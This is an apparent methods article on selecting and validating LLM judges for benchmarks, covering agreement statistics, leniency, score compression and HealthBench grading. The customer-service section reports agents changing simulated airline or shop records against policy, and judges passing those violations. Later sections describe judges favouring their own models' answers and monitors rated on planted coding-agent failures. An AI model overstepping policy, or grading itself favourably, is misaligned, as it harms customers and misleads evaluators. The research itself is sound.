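Yu and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge has a relatively limited effect on the final results. But they measured agreement on single replies, not how the game's scores change with a different judge. GPT-4o's error rate was 7.7% and Qwen2.5-72B's was 11.7%. In a game, one wrong reply can make the tested model rule out the correct card. If errors were independent, GPT-4o would give six correct replies in a row 62% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B only 48% of the time. The four-point difference in error rate therefore matters more here than it would in a test that averages separate scores.

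An evaluator can estimate in advance how many labels such a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two judges, the number is roughly

n = 7.85 × D / d²

where d is the difference in their agreement with people and D is the share of items on which exactly one of them matches the human label. If D is 12%, about the highest it could have been for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, detecting a difference of 4 points takes about 590 items and detecting one of 2 points takes about 2,400. Judges that make the same mistakes have a smaller D and need fewer labels.

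### HealthBench and the choice of statistic

HealthBench had far more labels. It used 34 general criteria, such as whether a reply refers an emergency to a doctor, and physicians decided whether chatbot replies met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases.

HealthBench compares graders by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria:

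F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

The evaluator calculates F1 once for "met" and once for "not met", then averages the two to get macro-F1. Physicians called 77% of the criteria met, so a grader that always says "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and became the official grader. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), it did at least as well as the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes, ranked in the top half of physicians in six, and never fell into the bottom third. When *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check, physicians scored 0.681 against one another, slightly below GPT-4.1.

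A score around 0.7 partly reflects disagreement between physicians. They gave conflicting verdicts on 22.5% of cases, and most cases had only two verdicts, so a grader that always sided with the majority would match only about 89% of individual verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between lenient and strict physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Replacing a few unusual physicians would therefore hardly make the labels cleaner. Adding missing context to the conversations might help a little, because physicians disagreed more often when information was missing.

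The check also leaves out most of the criteria the grader applies. GPT-4.1 graded 41,180 criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, and 15% were general ones like those in the check. Physicians had written the other 85% for specific conversations. A grader that handles the general criteria well may also handle these, but HealthBench's figures don't measure this.

Later studies have nevertheless kept GPT-4.1 because it won the original comparison. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) cites that result and consistency with earlier work as reasons for using it on HealthBench and another medical benchmark, LiveMedBench. The original comparison can't show that GPT-4.1 is still the best grader, since it didn't include models released since. In *MeditronFO*, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the full set of cases, compared with 0.672 for physicians. That is close to GPT-4.1's result, though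 the two graders were not in the same comparison.

Using a different statistic can lead to a different choice of judge from the same kind of labels. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 of HealthBench's physician labels. It compared them mainly on how often they marked a criterion as met, which the physicians did 77% of the time. GPT-5's rate was almost 19 points too low, and the largest open-weight models' rates were too high. *MAM-AI* chose GPT-OSS-120B, whose rate was only 3.8 points too low, partly because anyone can download it and reproduce the results.

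A judge could match the physicians' 77% by calling a random 77% of criteria met, so the MAM-AI team also checked agreement separately on the criteria that physicians had called met and those they had called unmet. Their choice makes sense for an evaluator who reports absolute scores, because a judge that is 19 points too strict makes every system look worse than it is. The same strictness might do no harm if the evaluator only ranks systems.

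### The best judge depends on the task

GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in the MAM-AI comparison but had the lowest correlation of the six Bloom judges in the table. Checking whether a medical reply contains a particular piece of advice is very different from scoring misbehaviour in a long transcript, and the two projects also used different prompts and statistics. Copying the choice of judge from one project to the other would have worked badly.

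Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, studied this variation across 11 models and 20 datasets with human labels. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench), includes translations, summaries, dialogues and reasoning. The models usually received the same instructions as the human raters.

GPT-4o had the highest average Spearman's rho on graded labels, at 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B. On categorical labels, it tied with Llama 3.1 70B at an average kappa of 0.28. GPT-4o's agreement varied widely by task. Its kappa was 0.84 when it judged which answer followed an instruction better, but −0.24 on one set of safety labels for chatbot conversations. On summaries, its rho was 0.35, below Mixtral 8x22B's 0.54.

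The paper's main results cover the six models that almost always gave a usable answer. GPT-4o was best or tied for best in 18 of the 32 comparisons between them, so choosing it for its average would have meant missing the best judge in the other 14. Bavaresco and colleagues criticise the common practice of using one model, often a GPT, to judge many different qualities, and recommend checking a judge against human labels for each task.

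All 11 models also agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts on graded labels. If the final scores should reflect expert opinion, labels from crowd workers could make every candidate judge look better than it is.

The models in JUDGE-BENCH are now old, but newer judges' agreement with human raters also varies with the task. In September and October 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared five newer judges on 5,003 rubric verdicts. The study drew nine sets of answers, which it calls panels, from seven benchmarks. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, and the other three are fast, lower-priced LLMs. The table shows how often each judge exactly matched the human verdict or rating, with the best result for each panel in bold.

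| Panel | Jev | Decider | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | **81.0%** | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Health replies (HealthBench) | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | **79.6%** | 76.4% |
| Language learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 13.4% | **47.1%** | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | **60.6%** | 59.5% |
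| Whole dialogues (FED) | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | **56.9%** | 46.9% |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6% | **63.1%** | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 68.7% | 69.5% | **71.6%** | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| Chat about topics (USR) | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | **65.6%** | 58.8% |
| Chat with a persona (USR) | 56.4% | 57.8% | **60.6%** | **60.6%** | 57.8% |

Gemini won or tied on five panels, but the Decider beat it by 17 points on the essays. Many smaller differences could be due to chance. There are 27 paired comparisons between Jev and the three LLMs, one for each LLM on each panel. Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. In eight others, the data showed that the judges were within 5 points of each other, and the remaining 11 were inconclusive. Only four of the eight significant differences remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

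Some of the winning scores are also suspect. The Decider's training data included labels from HelpSteer2, which may explain its lead there. A rule that ignores the replies and always predicts the same ratings scored 60.0% on that panel, more than any judge except the Decider. On the long answers, a rule that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer predicted 68.1% of the labels, and no judge did significantly better. An evaluator should include a simple rule like these among the candidates, because a judge that can't beat it may be getting no useful information from the answers.

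The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On the seven panels that used mostly rating scales, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On 84 of the errors that Jev was most confident about, the three LLMs gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 96% of their verdicts. About 50% would have matched if their errors had been unrelated to Jev's. As in Han and Kim's study, agreement between judges can't replace human labels.

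Human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics left out, such as how good an essay has to be for the top rating. In that case, improving the rubric could help more than changing the judge. The study didn't test this explanation.

### When a small lead is enough

An evaluator has to use some judge, so if the candidates cost about the same and have no other important differences, a small lead is a good enough reason to choose one, even if the lead isn't statistically significant. Claiming that the chosen judge is the best of those tested does require a significant lead, and readers can only assess that claim if they also see the rejected candidates' results.

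Practical problems can matter more than a small lead in agreement with human raters. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it refused to grade more than half of the responses. They used GPT-4.1 instead and checked it on 100 responses that two people had rated on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1 differed from either person by two or more points on only four responses. It is therefore usable for broad averages, but the two people gave the same rating only 56% of the time, so their ratings could hardly have distinguished between two good judges.

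A cheaper judge is good enough if the evaluator can rule out that it is much worse than the more expensive one. Finding no significant difference doesn't rule this out, because a small sample will often miss a large difference. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. The evaluator decides in advance how much agreement with human raters they are willing to lose, then accepts the cheaper judge only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that limit.

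*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to choose a grader for a Japanese version of HealthBench. Pairs of physicians had judged whether chatbot replies met 997 criteria, and the research team had settled their disagreements. Before comparing nine graders, the researchers set the largest acceptable loss in macro-F1 at 0.03. Among the graders that passed, they would choose one that ran on their own hardware or, if there was none, the cheapest commercial one. The table shows five of the nine.

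| Grader | Macro-F1 | Difference from the best (95% interval) | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | | own hardware |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.001 (−0.024 to 0.022) | $5.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −0.005 (−0.026 to 0.016) | $0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −0.027 (−0.050 to −0.006) | $2.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 | −0.056 (−0.086 to −0.026) | $1.11 |

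Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, became the main grader, and Gemini 3.8 Flash checked its results. Opus 5.5 also passed but cost seven times as much as Gemini. The roughly 55,000 verdicts needed to grade three replies from each of 18 systems on all 1,022 criteria would cost about $323 with Opus and $46 with Gemini. More reasoning lowered Qwen's score to 0.820 at the low setting and 0.825 at medium.

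This is a much stronger case for a cheaper judge than a list of similar scores, because the researchers fixed the rule beforehand and used paired intervals. But it applies only to these criteria and to replies from the three models in the sample. Qwen's score of 0.851 may also be slightly too high, because it comes from the same data the researchers used to select Qwen.

All nine graders scored higher than the 0.756 that physicians scored against each other, but the graders were measured against settled labels, which are less noisy than individual physicians' verdicts. Against the same labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, although they had an advantage because their own verdicts had helped determine those labels.

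Some rules for accepting a grader are too easy to pass. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians checked an automated grader on 159 replies without seeing its verdicts or each other's. The grader would pass if it scored at least as high as the physicians' lower quartile or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. A smaller sample widens the interval, so under the second condition an evaluator could make a mediocre grader pass by collecting fewer labels. In a non-inferiority test, a wider interval makes passing harder instead.

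If only the order of the systems matters, judges that give quite different scores may all be adequate. *MedPsy* (2026), which presents small medical models, graded replies to HealthBench's questions with three open-weight judges. CompassJudger-2-32B gave the highest scores throughout and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, but all three ranked the finished MedPsy models in the same order. They disagreed on how to rank two versions of another small model whose scores were close. An evaluator comparing systems as far apart as the finished MedPsy models could use the cheapest of these judges and spend the savings on more human labels.

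## Why some judges give nearly everything a high score

A judge may give nearly everything a high score because it is lenient, because it can't tell good answers from bad ones, or because the answers really are good. Leniency is a tendency to score higher than human raters do, which makes systems look better than they are. Score compression is scoring in so narrow a range that good and bad answers look alike, which makes it harder to tell which system is better.

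### Leniency and score compression

Suppose people score three systems' answers from 0 to 100, and two LLM judges score the same answers. The first, a shifted judge, scores every answer 15 points higher than people do. The second, a compressed judge, gives on average 70 points plus a fifth of the human score.

| System | Human average | Shifted judge | Compressed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 55 | 78 |
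| Y | 55 | 70 | 81 |
| Z | 70 | 85 | 84 |

Both judges are lenient and rank the systems correctly. The shifted judge keeps the 15-point gaps, but the compressed judge reduces them to 3 points.

The harm from compression depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose the standard deviation of a single system's scores is 15 points for the shifted judge and 6 points for the compressed judge. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between X and Y, an evaluator needs about 16 answers per system with the shifted judge and 63 with the compressed one. If the compressed judge's standard deviation were only 3 points, 16 answers would also be enough, because its scores would contain the same information in smaller units.

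Leniency also compresses scores near the top of a scale. On a 100-point scale, a judge that adds 15 points can't go above 100, so answers worth 85 and 100 get the same score.

### How missed errors shrink the gaps between systems

When a judge only passes or fails answers, two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If a share p of a system's answers is good, then

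observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the good answers that pass, and the second counts the bad answers that slip through. Subtracting one system's pass rate from another's gives

observed gap = true gap × J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. The table compares a careful and a lenient judge on two systems whose answers are actually correct 60% and 80% of the time.

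| | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| J | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Reported pass rate of the 60% system | 61% | 83% |
| Reported pass rate of the 80% system | 78% | 90% |
| Reported gap | 17 points | 7.6 points |
| Items per system for an 80% chance of detecting the gap | about 110 | about 310 |

The lenient judge needs about 2.8 times as many items. The smaller gap alone would require five times as many, but pass rates near 90% vary less by chance than those near 70%.

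A lenient pass/fail judge always compresses the gaps, because it passes bad answers, which lowers specificity and therefore J. On a scale with many points, a judge can be lenient and still preserve the gaps by adding a constant to every score, as the shifted judge does.

The judge still ranks the systems correctly as long as J is positive and its error rates are the same on every system. If the weaker system's wrong answers are more convincing, the order can reverse. The lenient judge would rank the 60% system first if its specificity on that system's answers fell from 0.40 to 0.20, while the careful judge's specificity would have to fall from 0.90 to below 0.48. One way to correct a judge's scores is to solve the equation for p, which requires knowing both error rates.

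Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, describe the same errors differently. They assume that a judge applies the right standard to a share P_c of the answers and passes a share P₊ of the rest, whatever their quality. Their algebra shows that P_c equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it is the same quantity as J. Substituting it into the first equation gives

observed pass rate − true rate = (1 − J) × (P₊ − p)

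J determines how often the judge is in effect guessing, and P₊ is how often those guesses are positive. The judge overrates a system only if P₊ is above the system's true rate. The careful judge has a P₊ of 0.67, so it slightly overrates the 60% system and slightly underrates the 80% system. The lenient judge has a P₊ of 0.97, so it overrates almost any system.

### A trivia test with clear answers

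Thakur and colleagues tested eleven language models and two simple scripts as judges on a task that leaves little room for disagreement. Nine systems answered 400 quiz questions from TriviaQA, and the judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with the reference answers in the prompt. When three people marked a sample of the answers, each agreed with the majority about 98.5% of the time.

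The table shows the scores of the system people rated lowest (the chat version of Llama 2 7B) and the one they rated highest (GPT-4 Turbo). The last column gives Spearman's rho between the judge's ranking and the human ranking, averaged over random samples of six systems.

| Judge | Lowest-rated system | Highest-rated system | Gap | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 56.0% | 91.5% | 35.5 | |
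| GPT-4 Turbo | 54.5% | 90.0% | 35.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.0% | 92.8% | 35.8 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.0% | 96.3% | 27.3 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 97.3% | 24.0 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.5% | 97.8% | 17.3 | 0.94 |
| Script that looks for a reference answer in the text | 39.0% | 70.0% | 31.0 | 0.99 |

The small judges gave scores that were too high and too close together. Llama 2 7B halved the gap between the two systems, yet still ranked the nine systems about as well as Llama 3 70B. The script was much too strict but had the highest rho. However, these systems were far apart, and a judge that halves the gaps would have more trouble ranking close competitors.

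Thakur and colleagues conclude that judges tend to pass answers when in doubt, because P₊, the estimated probability of doing so, was above 0.5 for ten of the eleven language models. These guesses inflate the average score only if P₊ is higher than the share of answers that are correct. About 70% of the answers were correct and GPT-4 Turbo had a P₊ of 0.69, so its guesses should hardly have changed its average. Its scores were about one point lower than the human ones. JudgeLM 7B was the one model below 0.5, with an estimated P₊ of 0.19, but its scores were about 5 points higher than the human ones, so that estimate is doubtful.

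These models date from 2024 or earlier and most are small, so the results are better evidence of how leniency works than of how lenient current judges are.

### High agreement from a judge that misses most errors

Leniency is easy to overlook when most answers are good. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found only about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but failed less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

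A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would agree with the experts on about 91% of these items, but its Youden's J would be only 0.21. The experts rated 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's feedback as valid and 86.5% of GPT-4's, a gap of 8.9 points. With this judge's ratings, the gap would be 1.9 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge, with a specificity of 53.5%, but it also had the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%. Jain and colleagues present this as a sign that a flagship model can be an unreliable judge. On these items, Gemini would agree with the experts only about 82% of the time. But its J is 0.37, while a judge that catches less than 25% of the bad feedback must have a J below 0.25. An evaluator who chose between these judges by percent agreement would pick the lenient one and get less information about which system is better.

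Kappa reveals some of this weakness. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models from April 2026. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 33 and 41 points lower than its raw agreement.

### Customer-service agents that break the rules

A lenient judge can do more harm when it grades agents, since an agent's mistake may change real records. The benchmark tau2-bench gives AI agents access to the database of a simulated airline or shop and has them serve simulated customers. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared several ways of grading 2,160 of these conversations. The study's main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed a conversation that ended politely after the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, even though the airline's policy didn't allow it.

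Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations. After weighting, their labels imply that the agents handled about 57% of all requests correctly. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly passed 39.9% of conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%, so its verdicts would give a success rate of about 95%. This gives a sensitivity of 0.97, a specificity of 0.08 and a J of 0.04. If one agent's true success rate were 20 points higher than another's, the rates measured with this judge would differ by less than one point.

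Running GPT-4.1 mini again would not have exposed the problem, because it gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations. Norman and colleagues also found two judges that were highly consistent between runs but strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, wrongly passed 13.1% of conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%. These errors nearly cancel out, so its estimate of the success rate would be almost exactly right. But its J was only about 0.46, so a 20-point difference between agents would appear as about 9 points. A judge that isn't lenient on average can therefore still hide much of the difference between systems.

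In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it. In 55 others, it did everything right. The table shows how the judges graded these conversations given the full transcript, with and without the company's policy in the prompt.

| Judge | Forbidden actions passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
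| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden action but failed most of the correct conversations. The larger set of 53 conversations in which the agent made any wrong decision about changing data gives a better estimate of the policy's effect on J. Without the policy, Sol passed 44 of the 55 correct conversations and failed 34 of these 53, for a J of 0.44. The policy made Sol stricter but worse at telling good conversations from bad ones, as it passed only 15 of the correct conversations and failed 51 of the incorrect ones, which lowered J to 0.23.

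Im does not establish why this happened. Sol may have marked conversations down for small mistakes. The human annotators counted a conversation as compliant if the final result followed the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake along the way and corrected it. A judge given the policy without this rule could easily have been harsher.

A script that checked only whether the task called for a database change and whether one had occurred also caught all 11 forbidden actions, and it failed just 2 of the correct conversations. It was certain to catch all 11, because Im counted an action as forbidden only if the task called for no change. The script needs to know in advance whether each task calls for a change, but an evaluator who has that information has no reason to leave this check to a language model.

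### Are weaker judges more lenient?

The trivia and customer-service results suggest that only weak judges are lenient. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 12 models that wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored each other's answers from 1 to 10. Models whose answers scored higher tended to give lower scores to others (r = −0.685).

With only 12 models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.90 to −0.18, and the researchers warn against reading it as a general relationship between quality and strictness. Part of the correlation also arises because models' scores for themselves don't count, so the best model's average covers only weaker models and the worst model's covers only stronger ones. Even if all 12 judges agreed exactly on the score for each answer, the correlation would be −1. Leaving out one model moves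 a judge's average only slightly, so real differences in strictness probably matter more, but the correlation still overstates how closely strictness tracks quality.

Differences in the judges' strictness hardly affected the models' ranking. When Margalit and colleagues adjusted for them, no model moved by more than two places. Every judge scored nearly the same set of models, so a generous judge raised all their scores by a similar amount.

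In a July 2026 study, Abdoli and colleagues found evidence that strong judges can be lenient too. They compared five frontier judges with native speakers who graded answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The average error in the table is the judge's score minus the human score, so a positive number means the judge was lenient. The average size of the errors ignores their direction. Both are in percentage points of the maximum score.

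| Judge | Average error | Average size of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 | 10.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.6 | 12.4 |

Four of the five judges were lenient. Grok 4.3 was the least lenient of the four on average but had the largest errors. It often scored well above or well below the human grader, and these errors mostly cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at the average error would think it was the second-best judge.

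However, the study's rubrics make this result more likely. Human graders added penalties only for errors they had found in each answer. A judge could overlook one of these errors but couldn't add another, so every disagreement about a penalty raised the score the judge gave. One answer about the nicknames of Iraqi banknotes earned no points and had six penalties, for a score of −70%. A judge that applied none of the penalties would have given it 0%.

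The judges also graded different sets of answers, because no judge graded answers from its own company's models. Grok 4.3 therefore didn't grade its own answers, which were the worst in the study and had the most errors a judge could miss. Each answer also had only one human grader. The study shows that frontier judges can be lenient, but its figures are a poor basis for ranking them by leniency.

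The other studies also show that a judge's capability doesn't always predict its leniency. GPT-4.1 was hardly better than GPT-4.1 mini at catching forbidden actions. In the MAM-AI comparison of medical judges, GPT-5 was almost 19 points too strict. Jain and colleagues found that models with high arena ratings could still miss most of the invalid feedback, and that newer judges were not consistently better than older ones at estimating its quality.

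Thakur and colleagues' two quantities help explain the mixed results. A weak judge has a low J, so its scores understate the gaps between systems. Its leniency depends on how it grades answers it can't classify reliably. Many models pass such answers, which makes weak judges look lenient, but Sol failed most of them once it had the policy. Replacing a lenient judge with a more capable one is therefore likely to increase J, but the new judge may still be somewhat lenient, or it may be too strict.

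### Scores drawn to the middle

On a scale with several points, a judge can be lenient with bad work and harsh with good work. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had frontier models grade clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for dementia. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set had about 100 drawings for each score.

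GPT-5 scored 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as 1s, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as 4s. It was within one point of the human score on 92% of all drawings, so this common measure of accuracy did not show the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 pulled scores towards the middle even more strongly, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

Any imperfect rater would compress scores towards the middle to some extent, since an error on a drawing worth 0 can only raise the score and an error on one worth 5 can only lower it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on the same kind of drawings. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, so GPT-5 compressed scores modestly more.

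The researchers also argue that GPT-5 could recognise the best drawings but avoided the top score. Their evidence is that it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings worth 4, but to only 22 of those worth 5. These counts show that GPT-5 was willing to use the top score. Since it did so slightly more often for the worse drawings, it may have been unable to tell the two groups apart.

Adding 30 example drawings with their scores, five for each level, helped mainly at the top of the scale. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on drawings worth 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those worth 0. Removing all medical terms from the prompt, in case they made the model cautious, reduced its accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

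A judge that compresses its scores into a narrow range can look lenient or strict, depending on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, GPT-5.4 failed 97% of the drawings that deserved to fail but passed only 45% of those that deserved to pass. Its J was 0.42, compared with 0.69 for the older GPT-5.

### What makes a judge lenient

A judge can't mark down an error it doesn't detect. In the trivia study, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person, place or thing, but only 33.9% of answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. Llama 3 70B caught 96.6% of the first kind and 23.3% of the second.

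Some of these vague answers may have passed because the judges weren't told to reject them. The human raters had a rule that an answer such as "December" is wrong if the reference is "December 20". The judges' standard prompt asked only whether the response was correct based on the references. Longer instructions slightly improved the best judges' agreement with the raters but reduced it for most of the other judges.

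Judges can also detect an error but lower the score too little for it, as Claude 3 Opus did when judging Arena-Hard. A more capable model would not necessarily fix this, because the problem is how the judge converts the errors it finds into a score.

A vague scale makes that conversion harder. In the 12-model study, scores of 7 to 9 all meant "mostly correct" with minor omissions or imprecision, and the prompt had no explanation of how a 7 differed from a 9. It included an instruction to use the full range and avoid clustering at 7 and 8, but judges still gave both answers the same score in 35% of the pairs they scored. Some of those ties were probably deserved, since at least one question was as simple as naming the capital of Australia.

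Missing information is another cause of high scores. Lin's judges gave higher scores when their prompts no longer included the official answers. In Im's study, a judge without the policy often couldn't know that an action was forbidden. But the policy did not help GPT-4.1 mini at all, so a judge must also be able to apply the information. Abdoli and colleagues found that all five judges made larger errors on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. Some cultural criteria, such as whether an answer sounds like natural Iraqi dialect, require knowledge that is hard to put in a rubric.

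Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from people to avoid extreme scores. Human raters often avoid them, and developers use human ratings to train models. The study did not test this explanation.

### How to check a judge

The most direct check for leniency is to plant answers known to be bad and count how many the judge passes, which estimates specificity without human labels. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes a large version of this check. The researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into records of AI coding sessions and had 16 models rate the severity of each from 1 to 10. Some models were systematically harsher than others.

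Thakur and colleagues tested LLM judges by replacing answers to trivia questions with "Yes" or "Sure". Llama 2 70B marked many of these replacements as correct, although it agreed fairly well with people on real answers. They suspect that it may have graded one of the reference answers in the prompt instead of the replacement.

The evaluator should plant good answers too, because a judge that fails everything also catches every planted error. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy would have looked perfect in a test with only the 11 forbidden actions. Eleven errors are also too few, because a judge that catches them all could still miss up to 24% of such errors (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a miss rate above 5% at the same confidence takes at least 59 planted errors with no misses. Planted errors are often more obvious than real ones, so the true specificity may be lower than the estimate.

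To check for compression, the evaluator can start with a histogram of the judge's scores. If nearly all of them are 8s and 9s, they do little to distinguish the systems. But a histogram doesn't show whether the high scores are wrong, since the answers may be good. One of the researchers in the 12-model study graded 588 of the answers and gave 90.3% of them at least 7 out of 10.

An evaluator can distinguish these cases by grouping the answers by human score and calculating the judge's average score for each group. A judge that scores every group too high by the same amount is lenient, while one that scores bad answers too high and good ones too low is compressing the scale. Random errors in the human labels also produce some of this second pattern, so averaging the scores of several raters makes the check more reliable.

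EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* tests separation without human scores for the individual answers. The judge grades creative writing by 19 models, with 19 pieces from each model and 36 criteria per piece. One measure is the standard deviation of the models' average scores, which is low if the judge gives all the models similar averages. Another is the F-statistic, which compares the differences between models with the variation within each model. With n pieces per model, it is

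F = n × variance of the models' averages / average variance within a model

In the example with systems X, Y and Z, 19 answers per system would give an F of 19 for the shifted judge and 4.75 for the compressed judge. The F-statistic measures separation better than the standard deviation does, because multiplying all of a judge's scores by a constant doesn't change F. A judge can increase the standard deviation just by using more extreme scores.

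Neither measure shows whether the judge separates the models for the right reasons. A judge that scored only on length could get a high F if some models always wrote more than others. Judgemark therefore bases only half of its final score on these two measures, and the other half on correlations with Chatbot Arena ratings and with EQ-Bench's own test of emotional intelligence. Neither correlation depends on the absolute level of the scores, so an evaluator still needs planted errors or human labels to detect leniency.

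## A judge's bias toward its own family, and whether more judges remove it

A lenient judge can still rank systems correctly, provided it is equally lenient towards all of them. The systems a judge is most likely to favour are itself and other models from the same developer. Evaluators often face this problem because a model good enough to be the default judge is usually also near the top of the leaderboard, where a few points decide the order.

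Anthropic's models did better on Arena-Hard when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but this doesn't show which judge was biased. Claude 3 Opus may have overrated these models, or GPT-4 Turbo may have underrated them.

### Separating bias from quality

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own answers higher than others' when human annotators consider them equally good. Family preference is the same bias towards answers from other models in the judge's family. A strong model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them, so measuring either bias requires a reference outside the judge, such as human scores or an answer key.

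Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.5 out of 10 and its rivals' answers 7.5, while human raters give them 8.0 and 7.4. The raw difference is 1.0, but people also prefer the judge's answers, by 0.6. A better measure subtracts the judge's general leniency:

self-preference = (judge's score − human score, for its own answers) − (judge's score − human score, for other answers)

This gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also warn that raw score differences reflect both bias and quality. They use verdicts from other language models as the reference, which is cheaper than human scoring but misses any bias those models share with the judge.

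The formula can still mislead if the judge and the human raters use the scale differently, as Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites*. For example, the compressed judge from the previous section gives 70 points plus a fifth of the human score. If people give its own answers 80 and a rival's 60, the judge gives them 86 and 82. The formula then yields (86 − 80) − (82 − 60) = −16, so the judge appears biased against itself although it scores both models' answers by the same rule. Spiliopoulou and colleagues use a statistical model to separate bias from differences in scale use, and they find that judges also rate models from their own family too highly.

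For pairwise comparisons with known correct answers, the calculation is simpler. If a judge's answer is better in 60% of pairs and the judge picks its own answer in 74%, its bias is 14 percentage points.

### Arena's comparison of twelve judges

In September 2026, Arena published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which compares LLM judges with the people who vote on Arena's site. Its main finding is that the judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30% to 51% would be a 70% increase.

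In a study summarised by Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, including some in which the judge had written one of the answers. Most of the judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. They also agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

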